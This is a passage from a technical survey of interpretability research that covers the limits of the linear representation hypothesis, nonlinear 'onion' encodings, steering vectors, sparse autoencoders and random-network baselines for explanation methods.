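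It is less clear whether the tiling itself is arbitrary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that many tilings of a curve are equally valid, so two training runs could produce different dictionaries without either being wrong. But in Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count in much the same way. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line, where the count is zero, fixes the pattern. A smooth ring has no starting point, so its tiling could be much less stable.

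### The version that falls

Not every feature is a single direction that can be understood separately from the others. The character-count curve is the best evidence for this, and the weekday ring is weaker evidence than it first seemed. These cases don't refute addition and scaling, or the weak hypothesis, since the models still have many properties that a linear probe can read.

SAEs are the most affected when researchers treat the dictionary as an inventory of features, because the number of entries for a curve depends on the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty as well as on the model. Transcoders and feature circuits have the same problem. So does parameter decomposition if it requires each part to read one direction and write one direction, since even a rotation of a plane needs two such parts. Steering can fail when it follows a straight line between two points on a curve or assumes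 that equal steps have equal effects. A probe for one chosen property still works, as long as researchers don't treat its direction as the whole representation. Distributed alignment search and circuit analysis with whole attention heads do not depend on features being single directions.

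## One direction, several meanings: when a vector's length changes what it does

The circles for weekdays and months need more than one dimension, but they are compatible with what Olah called intensity as scaling, the tenet that a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same thing. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes networks for which this tenet is false. The researchers trained networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest ones used a vector's direction to record which token had occurred and its length to record the token's position in the sequence.

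### Storing a sequence in layers

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older design than the transformer. A GRU reads one token at a time and updates a single state vector of N numbers after each one. Csordás and colleagues gave the GRU up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a signal to start repeating them. After the signal, the GRU received its own previous output as its next input, so the state vector had to contain all the information about the sequence when the signal arrived.

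The researchers also built a toy model that shows the encoding in its simplest form. The first token's vector enters the state at full length, the second at 0.4 of its length, the third at 0.4² = 0.16, and so on. If the tokens a, b and c have perpendicular unit vectors, the sequence "c a b" produces the state

h = 1·c + 0.4·a + 0.16·b.

To repeat the sequence, the network first outputs c, the token with the largest coefficient, and subtracts it at length 1. The largest remaining coefficient is a's, so the network outputs a and subtracts it at length 0.4, which leaves b. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer before it can read the next.

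The network still decodes repeated tokens correctly. With a factor of 0.4, "a b b" becomes a + 0.56b. The network outputs a, then b, and after subtracting 0.4b it has 0.16b left for the third token. This works for any factor below 0.5 because the later layers together add up to less than the current one. With a factor of 0.6, "a b b b" would give b a coefficient of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176, which is larger than a's coefficient of 1, so the network would wrongly output b first.

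A linear probe cannot recover the second token from such a state. In three-token sequences made only of a and b, the coefficients of a and b always add up to 1.56, so b's coefficient determines the state, and a linear probe can only separate states by a threshold on that coefficient. When the second token is b, the coefficient is 0.4, 0.56, 1.4 or 1.56. When the second token is a, it is 0, 0.16, 1 or 1.16. As the coefficient increases, the second token switches from a to b, back to a and back to b, so no single threshold separates the two cases.

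The small trained GRUs gave similar results. With N = 64, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence from the state only 1% of the time, a small nonlinear network 4%, and a probe designed to peel off one layer after another 97%. As a control, the researchers trained GRUs of the same size that did not receive their own outputs back and therefore could not peel. These learned a different encoding, and a linear probe recovered 89% of their sequences.

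Csordás and colleagues also tried to edit single tokens in the stored sequence, using two methods. In the first, they used a version of distributed alignment search to look for a separate subspace for each position, or each pair of neighbouring tokens, and swapped that subspace's contents between two runs. In the second, the onion edit, they added sⱼ(E_new − E_old) to the state, where E_new and E_old are learned vectors for the new and old tokens and sⱼ is a learned scale for position j. The table gives the share of edits that produced exactly the intended sequence.

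| Edit | N = 48 | N = 64 | N = 128 | N = 256 | N = 512 | N = 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the subspace for one position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap the subspaces for token pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

When the researchers fixed the two parameters that control how the scale changes with position, the onion edit's accuracy fell to 21%, so the scale matters. The learned scale may differ between coordinates, so the trained networks match the toy model only approximately. The edit also works on the largest networks, even though they have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think the edit imitates that storage closely enough to succeed. A successful edit is therefore only limited evidence about how a network stores something.

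The small networks probably use onions to save space. Thirty tokens and nine positions make 270 combinations, too many for each to have a well-separated direction in 64 dimensions, whereas an onion needs only 30 directions.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) divides the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that features are linearly embedded in the activations and the claim that a linear function can read them out. The toy onion satisfies the first claim, because its state is a sum of vectors such as "b in second place" and "a in third place", but it violates the second. In Olah's terms, addition holds and scaling fails, since 0.4b and 0.16b stand for different facts rather than different amounts of one fact. An SAE trained on such states might well learn 30 entries, one per token, whose labels would leave out the order of the sequence,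 which is the point of the task.

A commenter on Smith's 2024 post, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, suggested that a structure that clearly serves an algorithm but does not fit the feature model would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The onion is such a structure, and it refutes the strong hypothesis as a claim about neural networks in general. Its relevance to language models is less clear, because onions allow a network to retrieve items only in sequence and appeared only in small GRUs. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn them too, since a large language model also has to fit many features into a limited space, but they did not test this.

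### One vector, four behaviours

Hewitt, a researcher at Columbia University, wanted counterexamples in common language models with common steering goals. He trained his steering vectors by gradient descent, which means adjusting the vector in many small steps, instead of subtracting one average activation from another. The training data pair requests with responses that show the desired behaviour. One of his four tasks is negative sentiment, where a request might be for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop and another language model judges whether the response is negative. The model's weights stay fixed, and training changes only the vector v. In outline, it minimises

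−log p(desired response | request, v) + β·KL.

The first term falls as the steered model makes the desired responses more probable. The second, weighted by β, is a penalty that discourages the vector from changing the model's predictions more than necessary. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v to work at four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers the model for the first task alone, adding α₂v steers it for the second alone, and so on. This contradicts the assumption that scaling a vector changes only the intensity of its effect, because the four strengths would then produce different amounts of one behaviour.

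The second experiment is a counterexample to composition as addition. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer a model to do a different task, but whose sum steers it to do an unrelated third task. If the vectors added like features, their sum would produce both original behaviours together.

A few ordinary neurons are enough to make this possible. Let α be the strength of some direction, and suppose that three ReLU neurons read it with different thresholds and a later layer combines them as

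ReLU(α − 1) − 2·ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3).

The result is zero up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, returns to zero at α = 3 and stays there. Several such groups, set to different ranges, would give one direction a different effect at each strength. The effects of two vectors can also fail to add. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs 0 if only one vector is present, contributing either x = 0.8 or y = 0.8, but outputs 0.6 if both are present. Transformers contain many nonlinear units, so it would be more surprising if no vectors behaved in these ways than if some did.

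Testing a steering vector at one strength gives little information about its effects at other strengths. Researchers who have checked a vector at α = 4 cannot assume that α = 2 produces a milder version of the same effect. They also cannot assume that two vectors are safe together because each is safe alone.

Conversely, many directions can produce one behaviour. According to the post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, an optimiser produced 1,558 mutually perpendicular coding vectors for Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. If "write code" were a single feature with a single direction, at most one of these vectors could point along it.

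### What would make a vector natural

One objection to Hewitt's experiments is that his vectors are artificial. An optimiser that can adjust thousands of coordinates will probably find a vector that meets four requirements, and the model may never produce anything like it while processing text. On this view, the vectors do not represent features, so their behaviour is irrelevant to a hypothesis about features.

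Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to consider the usual alternatives, differences of means and SAE directions, any more natural. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and researchers do not agree on what an atomic feature is. He adds that gradient-trained vectors steer better and degrade text quality less. He argues that anyone who wants to rely on naturalness should define it formally and defend the definition, and he accepts that this may be possible.

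The point about performance is the weakest part of this reply, because a vector could control a behaviour very well by acting on the later layers in a way that ordinary activations never do. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) reports results consistent with this possibility. It tested whether steering vectors, when decomposed with an SAE, contain the entry for the concept they are supposed to represent, using 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT. The matching entry was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, and the rate was not significantly above chance for any of the 20 combinations of method and layer. Gradient-trained vectors had the largest effects on behaviour, yet they were nearly perpendicular to the matching SAE directions.

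But Shukla's results do not favour the usual alternatives either. Vectors that researchers compute analytically, without gradient training, seemed to line up with the dictionary, but mostly with entries for formatting and syntax. This supports Hewitt's view that there is no special reason to think such vectors are the model's own concepts. A third possibility is that the dictionary is at fault. If an SAE spreads a concept over many entries, as it does with the days of the week, a search for one matching entry will fail even when the steering vector is exactly right.

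One result does connect ordinary steering vectors to the model's own computation. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, took the matrix that converts a model's last activation into next-token scores and applied it to earlier layers to measure how readable a concept already was there. Across 24 pairs of opposed concepts and five models, the peak of this measure predicted how well steering would work, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. So difference-of-means steering seems to depend on whether the model represents the concept in a form that is readable through its own output matrix. It would be useful to test whether gradient-trained vectors also work where the concept is not readable. If they do, the two kinds of vector differ measurably, and a definition of naturalness could start from that difference.

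Such a definition has to meet three conditions. It can't mention adding or scaling, because the hypothesis would then be true by definition. It must include at least some of the vectors that researchers use, or the hypothesis could hold without supporting any of their methods. It has to apply to strengths as well as directions, because the direction never changes in Hewitt's first experiment. A vector might be natural at the strength it has on ordinary text but unnatural at five times that strength.

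### States that no prompt produces

The simplest candidate is to call an internal state natural if some prompt produces it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steered states almost never meet this standard. (A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space, and the function here takes prompts to activations.)

Mishra and colleagues start from the fact that a model with a finite vocabulary and context window has finitely many prompts. The activations that prompts produce are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, and a random shift from one point lands on another with probability zero. Real steering vectors are not random, because researchers compute them from the model's own activations. To cover vectors computed as differences of means, Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between a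 steered activation and the activation that some other prompt produces. With smooth activation functions, this distance is an analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero, so finding one setting of the weights where the distance is not zero is enough to show that the two activations almost surely differ. They also show that if someone chooses a vector to hit another prompt's activation, the match almost surely breaks at the next token.

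The theorem is weaker than it may sound because it sets no minimum on how far a steered state is from natural ones, and that distance is what matters for naturalness. Almost any change to an activation, even by one part in a billion, leads to a state that no prompt produces exactly. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round.

In their experiments, Mishra and colleagues used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompts from unsteered activations in three small models, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token. When they made it choose the nearest token anyway, it usually reconstructed the original prompt. Steering had moved the activations away from the original prompt's without bringing them close to those of any other prompt of the same length.

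They then tried to produce the steered behaviour by putting examples of it in the prompt instead of steering. With 32 or 64 examples, a small Llama model often behaved as if steered, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than they were with no examples. The two methods apparently produce similar behaviour in different ways.

Defining natural activations as those a prompt can produce therefore excludes too much, because it rejects difference-of-means vectors along with Hewitt's. A workable definition would need to specify how close an activation must be to natural ones, and the activation's length could be part of that test. According to *a geometric account of activation steering through angle*, a LessWrong post, critics of ordinary steering argue that adding a vector can change an activation's length so much that the model works less well. Some researchers now rotate the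 activation towards the concept vector and keep its length fixed. This improves steering on several benchmarks, but the post argues that earlier work had not properly tested whether the length must stay exactly the same.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Prompts can also change what a direction indicates, without any intervention. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each with both possible answers, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the answer token to separate factual from non-factual answers. They then measured the margin, the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the other, summed over all questions. A negative margin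 means the probe overall rates false answers as more factual than true ones.

A few lines of text made the margin negative. When Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of wrong answers, the probe's readings on new science questions reversed, as did those of a probe for ethical answers. The "factuality" probe had probably learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore retrained it with opposite-day examples included, so that its direction had to track the truth even when the expected answers were wrong.

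In longer conversations, the improved probe's readings also reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, while its readings on general science questions stayed roughly the same. In one conversation, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The model's answers changed in a similar pattern. Its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%, while its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero.

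Most of the experiments replayed a finished script instead of having the model write its own replies, but a real conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. The readings changed much less after science-fiction stories on similar themes. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version almost none, so larger models may be more prone to it.

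Lampinen and colleagues think the change reflects role-play rather than a change of belief. If they are right, the direction may always have meant something like "true according to the character who is speaking". A character who believes in chakras can still know that sound does not travel through a vacuum, which would explain why the general questions were unaffected. The mistake would then be the label "factuality", which fits short prompts but not long role-plays. But the probe results are also consistent with the model reorganising its representation during the conversation.

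Under either explanation, the assumption that a direction keeps its meaning in every context fails, but addition and scaling can still hold. The two kinds of answer remain separable along the same line after the reversal, but in the opposite order. The definition by Lee and colleagues allows a direction's meaning to vary with context, because each claim holds only for a stated distribution of inputs. A lie detector that uses the direction, however, has to work on conversations its designers did not anticipate. SAE labels also depend on directions keeping their meaning, since an analyst assigns each entry one label for all texts.

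The effect of steering can also reverse with context. In a separate experiment, the researchers fitted a direction at the token before the answer, where an intervention can still change the answer. Pushing along it made the model more likely to answer yes with no preceding conversation and after the conversation about consciousness, but less likely after the chakra conversation. A vector that works in two contexts can therefore fail in a third. This direction is not the one in the main experiments, so the result doesn't show that the "factuality" direction itself controls the answers.

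### Representations or interventions

Hewitt's experiments refute linearity as a general rule about interventions. They do not show that a transformer's natural representations are nonlinear, because a model's response to an added vector depends on all the computation after that point, and the model may never produce that vector on its own. Hewitt allows that some directions may be truly linear, but he objects to relying on linearity before testing it.

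One could test whether his vectors are relevant to natural representations by running the model on ordinary text and measuring how strongly its activations extend along v. If they never reach the four strengths, the experiment concerns only states that researchers create. If they do, and passages at different strengths have different meanings, v would be a real counterexample to scaling in a language model. So far, though, Gupta and colleagues have found that weekday activations from text usually behave as scaling predicts.

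The onion representation arises naturally and violates the scaling assumption, but only in small recurrent networks. These results therefore don't refute the weak hypothesis for transformers, and the strong one remains unproven. But a common argument for both no longer holds, namely that a concept must be stored as a direction because adding a vector produces the corresponding behaviour. Shukla's results suggest that a vector can produce the behaviour without resembling the SAE's direction for the concept, and the coding vectors show that hundreds of unrelated directions can produce a behaviour equally well.

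## Explanations of random networks: what happens when a method has nothing to find

If a steering vector can change a model's behaviour without resembling the model's own representation of the concept, a method can appear to work without revealing how the network stores anything. One check is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. A researcher can use a network's random weights from before the first training step, or replace a trained network's weights with random numbers. This network has the same layers as the trained one and accepts the same text, but it cannot do any task. If the method still produces well-labelled features or a neat algorithm for it, similar findings in a trained network are not, by themselves, evidence of anything the network learned.

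### A dead fish and an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small volumes of the brain separately, without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests on noise produce about fifty false positives.

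*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects comparable results for neural networks. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, can still look plausible after researchers randomise the network's weights. Probes, SAEs, circuit searches and causal abstraction have also produced explanations of random networks. In a small demonstration, the paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained copy of BERT, an early Google language model. Many of the main directions of variation in the untrained model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the 5% significance level without correction for multiple comparisons. A probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

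These two results have different causes. The correlations would probably disappear after a correction for the number of tests, but the probe's success might not, because an untrained transformer does receive the text, whereas a dead salmon takes in nothing from a photograph. Each word enters the network as its own vector, and random layers scramble these vectors without erasing them. A probe can therefore learn to recognise a review containing "awful", even though the network never learned anything about sentiment. To rule out this explanation for a probe's success on a trained network, a researcher has to compare that network with a random one, not just with chance.

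### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the normal models and on three random versions:

- Pythia as it was before its first training step.
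- Pythia with random numbers in every weight matrix, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights.
- The same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors with which tokens enter the model) left in place.

As a negative control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector at every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

A language model described each of 100 entries sampled from each SAE, then judged from the description whether marked tokens in other texts activated the entry. The score is the probability that the model ranks a true example above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance. The SAEs' reconstructions were often similar in quality too. The gap between trained and random versions was wider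 in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that such scores separated the two.

Some entries from random models show how this can happen. One was active on the word "trainers" in a text about tennis coaches, a text about medical simulators and an advertisement for running shoes. Another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville" and in "Tony Stark". Such an entry is easy to describe correctly because it responds to one token, whatever the token means.

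Random layers preserve these entries because multiplying by a weight matrix changes the directions in a sparse sum but not their strengths. If an input vector is x = Dz, where D contains the directions and z their sparse strengths, a random weight matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, and an SAE can still find z. Random networks may also create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random MLP, an SAE needed fewer active entries to reconstruct the output than to reconstruct the noise itself. They do not know which of the two effects matters more in transformers.

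So defenders of SAEs can reasonably reply that an untrained transformer still carries the structure of its input, and that an SAE that finds an entry for "trainers" has described that structure correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this. They claim only that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found something the network learned to compute.

The trained and random models also differed in the entropy of the tokens that activate an entry. This entropy is zero if an entry is active on a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, while in random models it was generally lower and did not grow in the same way. More importantly, some entries in the trained models were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, whereas in the random models descriptions got worse as the tokens became more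 varied. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, but it distinguishes trained from random models, which the standard score does not.

The result may also be partly specific to language. In earlier work on chess, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that many concepts in language are tied to rare words, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or match any token.

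### A random dictionary for a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on activations from normal language models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary directions never change, and the encoder learns when to use them. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's reading directions never change, so chance largely determines which texts activate each dictionary entry. In the soft-frozen version, each dictionary direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

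They scored these SAEs on several standard tests. Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The probing test picks the entry that best distinguishes a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that entry alone predicts it. In the editing test, they change the entries active on "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving the others unchanged. The table gives results for one type of SAE at layer 12, with about 160 entries active per token.

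| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one entry | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On another test of automatically written labels, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of entries scored above 0.7.

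Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. In their abstract, they compare the SAEs with the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline does well on every test. In repeated runs across three model layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on reconstructing activations, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing.

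An edit that does nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because it leaves every other fact alone and fails only to change the target. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than no edit. At layer 19 of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained one, so the tie there mainly shows that the edits hardly worked.

The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37°, which is enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature that was at right angles to it before. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These SAEs could have learned a good deal about the model's features, so their success does not show that learning is unnecessary.

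The probing result is more troubling, because here even fully frozen dictionary directions came close to trained ones. The test picks the best of the 73,728 entries in Gemma's dictionary for each concept, and with that many candidates, some will track almost any concept by chance, much as some part of the salmon's brain tracked emotions. Frozen encoders can also get meaningful labels because Gemma itself is trained. Texts with related meanings often have similar activations, so even a random reading direction can pick out a meaningful group of them. The label then describes something real in the model, but it does not show that the SAE found the model's own feature. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that in image models the standard SAE scores do not even correlate with one another.

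Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true feature directions were known. They generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 feature directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (3 of the 3,200 in one case). The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input, recovered 99.9%. The data were therefore sufficient to identify the right dictionary, but the other three types failed to find it despite reconstructing the vectors fairly well. With more realistic frequencies, where a few features are common and most are rare, the best type recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them common features.

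### How any algorithm can fit any network

Causal abstraction changes the network's internal state and checks the effect on the output, so it might seem safer. An invertible function φ, the alignment map, translates activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the proposed algorithm's variables. The researcher replaces the values of some of these variables in a base run with their values from a source run, then uses φ⁻¹ to translate the result back into activations. The interchange accuracy is the share of these swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

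In distributed alignment search, φ is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. If φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
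- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

A small example shows how the proof works. Take a network that receives two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its hidden layer has two neurons. Here are two algorithms for the same task:

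- Algorithm A sets v = a, then outputs 1 if v and b are both 1.
- Algorithm B sets v = 1 if a and b are equal and v = 0 otherwise, then outputs 1 if v and b are both 1.

The inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 produce four different activations. Let φ map them to the coordinates (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first coordinate stands for v. A value of 3 or 4 means v = 1 for algorithm A, and a value of 1 or 4 means v = 1 for algorithm B. The second coordinate identifies the base input.

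With 01 as the base and 10 as the source, copying the first coordinate gives (3, 2). No input produces this point, so φ⁻¹ may send it to any activation not already in use. Algorithm A predicts an output of 1, since v is now 1 and b is still 1, while Algorithm B predicts 0. We can make either algorithm pass by choosing an activation from which the network produces the output that algorithm predicts. The table shows this and three other swaps.

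| Base | Source | Coordinates after the swap | Output A predicts | Output B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 10 | (3, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 00 | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 00 | (1, 4) | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | (4, 3) | 0 | 0 |

We can choose an activation separately for each of the twelve mixed points. One choice of φ gives algorithm A a perfect score, and another gives algorithm B a perfect score on the same network. Neither score depends on the network's internal computation, because φ itself supplies the answers. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. There are always enough activations, because the mixed points are countable and the activations that lead to any given output are uncountable. A rotation doesn't allow this, because where it sends a few points determines where it sends all the others.

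### Perfect scores on random language models

The theorem covers only networks that perform the task, which random networks do not. But Sutter and colleagues found experimentally that a flexible map can succeed on random networks too. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. They trained an invertible neural network as φ, and it reached 100% interchange accuracy with random language models of every size.

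A random Pythia model cannot identify who receives the mango, but its activations still contain the names and their order. The map can learn to solve the task itself by working out the answer from this information and constructing an activation that makes the random layers output it.

More flexible maps scored well earlier in training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Simpler nonlinear maps reached perfect scores only later. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, and it scored nearly perfectly only with the fully trained model.

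In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and its accuracy was low. The map had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for who is giving. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed this. Similarly, the theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited sample or that it would work on new inputs.

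### The dilemma over linear maps

These results present researchers with what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss structure that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever they look for.

Swaps of linear subspaces failed in the small recurrent networks that store sequences as onions, so the first danger is real. A researcher who trusted only linear maps would have concluded that the networks did not keep the tokens separately. Allowing unrestricted maps would not have settled the question, because they could have been used to confirm either answer.

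But the success of the onion edit suggests that a specific nonlinear hypothesis can be testable. The edit assumes a nonlinear representation, though it has a definite form and too little freedom to produce the right answers by itself. The test is uninformative if researchers choose the form of the map only after seeing the data.

Researchers still have no agreed rule for how much freedom a map should have. They had the same argument about probes, since a powerful probe may learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Their proposals included controls for how much a probe can memorise and plots of accuracy against complexity, but none settled the matter. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to believe the features are linear. They are inclined to trust the linear results on Pythia because those results tracked the model's own progress,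 but they admit they cannot justify this formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Besides flexible maps, redundancy in a network can allow several explanations to fit. Suppose a network's output is on whenever at least one of two neurons is on, and both neurons compute the same correct answer. A researcher who switches off everything except neuron 1 sees the behaviour survive and concludes that neuron 1 is the circuit. Another researcher, who keeps only neuron 2, concludes that neuron 2 is the circuit. Both circuits are sufficient and neither could be smaller. Simplicity gives no reason to prefer one, because the two neurons are interchangeable.

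Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for explanations in toy networks small enough to allow it. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Many circuits remained after they kept only those that were both faithful to the network and as small as possible. Sutter and colleagues add that, in this work, several algorithms can fit one network and one algorithm can fit several different subspaces of it. We can't infer from toy networks how many circuits fit a behaviour in a large language model, where nobody can search exhaustively. But larger networks have more components to combine, so there is no reason to expect fewer.

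This is the identifiability problem again, for circuits instead of dictionaries. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, stress that what evidence can identify depends on how researchers can interact with the network. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised. Only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, the two researchers above could settle their disagreement by switching off each neuron on its own. If either neuron were the whole circuit, switching it off would stop the behaviour. The behaviour continues in both cases, so neither circuit is a complete account. The correct description includes both neurons and the fact that either is enough.

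Joshi and colleagues also warn against generalising from a successful intervention. Changing some activations may change a model's refusals on the prompts tested but fail against new jailbreaks.

### Which controls help

In all of these failures, researchers treated a good score as evidence without knowing what score they would get if the claimed structure were absent. Some of the failures do not come from the linear representation hypothesis. Circuit searches over neurons or attention heads do not depend on it, and causal abstraction became uninformative when Sutter and colleagues stopped requiring linearity. Giving up the hypothesis therefore does not prevent these failures, and it makes the problem worse unless something replaces it.

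The remedies differ, because the good scores have different sources.

| Method | What researchers found without the claimed structure | Controls that help |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Plausible maps after randomising the weights | Compare with maps from a randomised network |
| Probes | Better than chance on an untrained network | Measure the gain over a random network; limit the probe's complexity |
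| Sparse autoencoders | Good label scores with a random network or a partly random dictionary | Use both as baselines; measure how far entries depend on single tokens |
| Circuit analysis | Many circuits for one behaviour, and circuits in random networks | Use more kinds of intervention; report every circuit that fits |
| Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps | Perfect interchange accuracy on random language models | Fix the form of the map in advance; test it on names it has not seen |

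*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test for comparing a trained network with random ones. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised networks. If k of the randomised networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 randomised networks that all score worse than the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. In the paper's probing experiments, the test removed some of the false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller.

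Researchers can randomise all of a network's weights or only some of them. Randomising everything except the trained embeddings shows whether the information was already present in them, and randomising a single block shows whether a finding depends on that block. Some of these controls take little compute even for large models. Randomly rotating the activations at one layer, for example, needs no retraining.

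The paper also asks researchers to state in advance what an explanation is supposed to do. They should specify a range of questions q about the network, such as what happens when a given component is off, a set of permitted explanations e, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The quality of an explanation is then its average error,

L(e) = average over q of D(network's true answer to q, e's answer to q).

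The task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest error, ignoring unimportant differences between explanations. If several are tied, the result should include all of them. Interchange accuracy is a special case, equal to 1 − L when the questions are swaps and each answer is either right or wrong.

One objection is that each of these failures calls for a better method rather than statistics. The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on probes and random baselines for SAEs, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This seems right, but the framework does not make an ambiguous task identifiable. Comparing a trained network with random ones tests whether training made a difference. Two incompatible circuits can both pass that test, and choosing between them requires an intervention for which they predict different results.

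## What sparse autoencoders found when they looked for a fixed list of features

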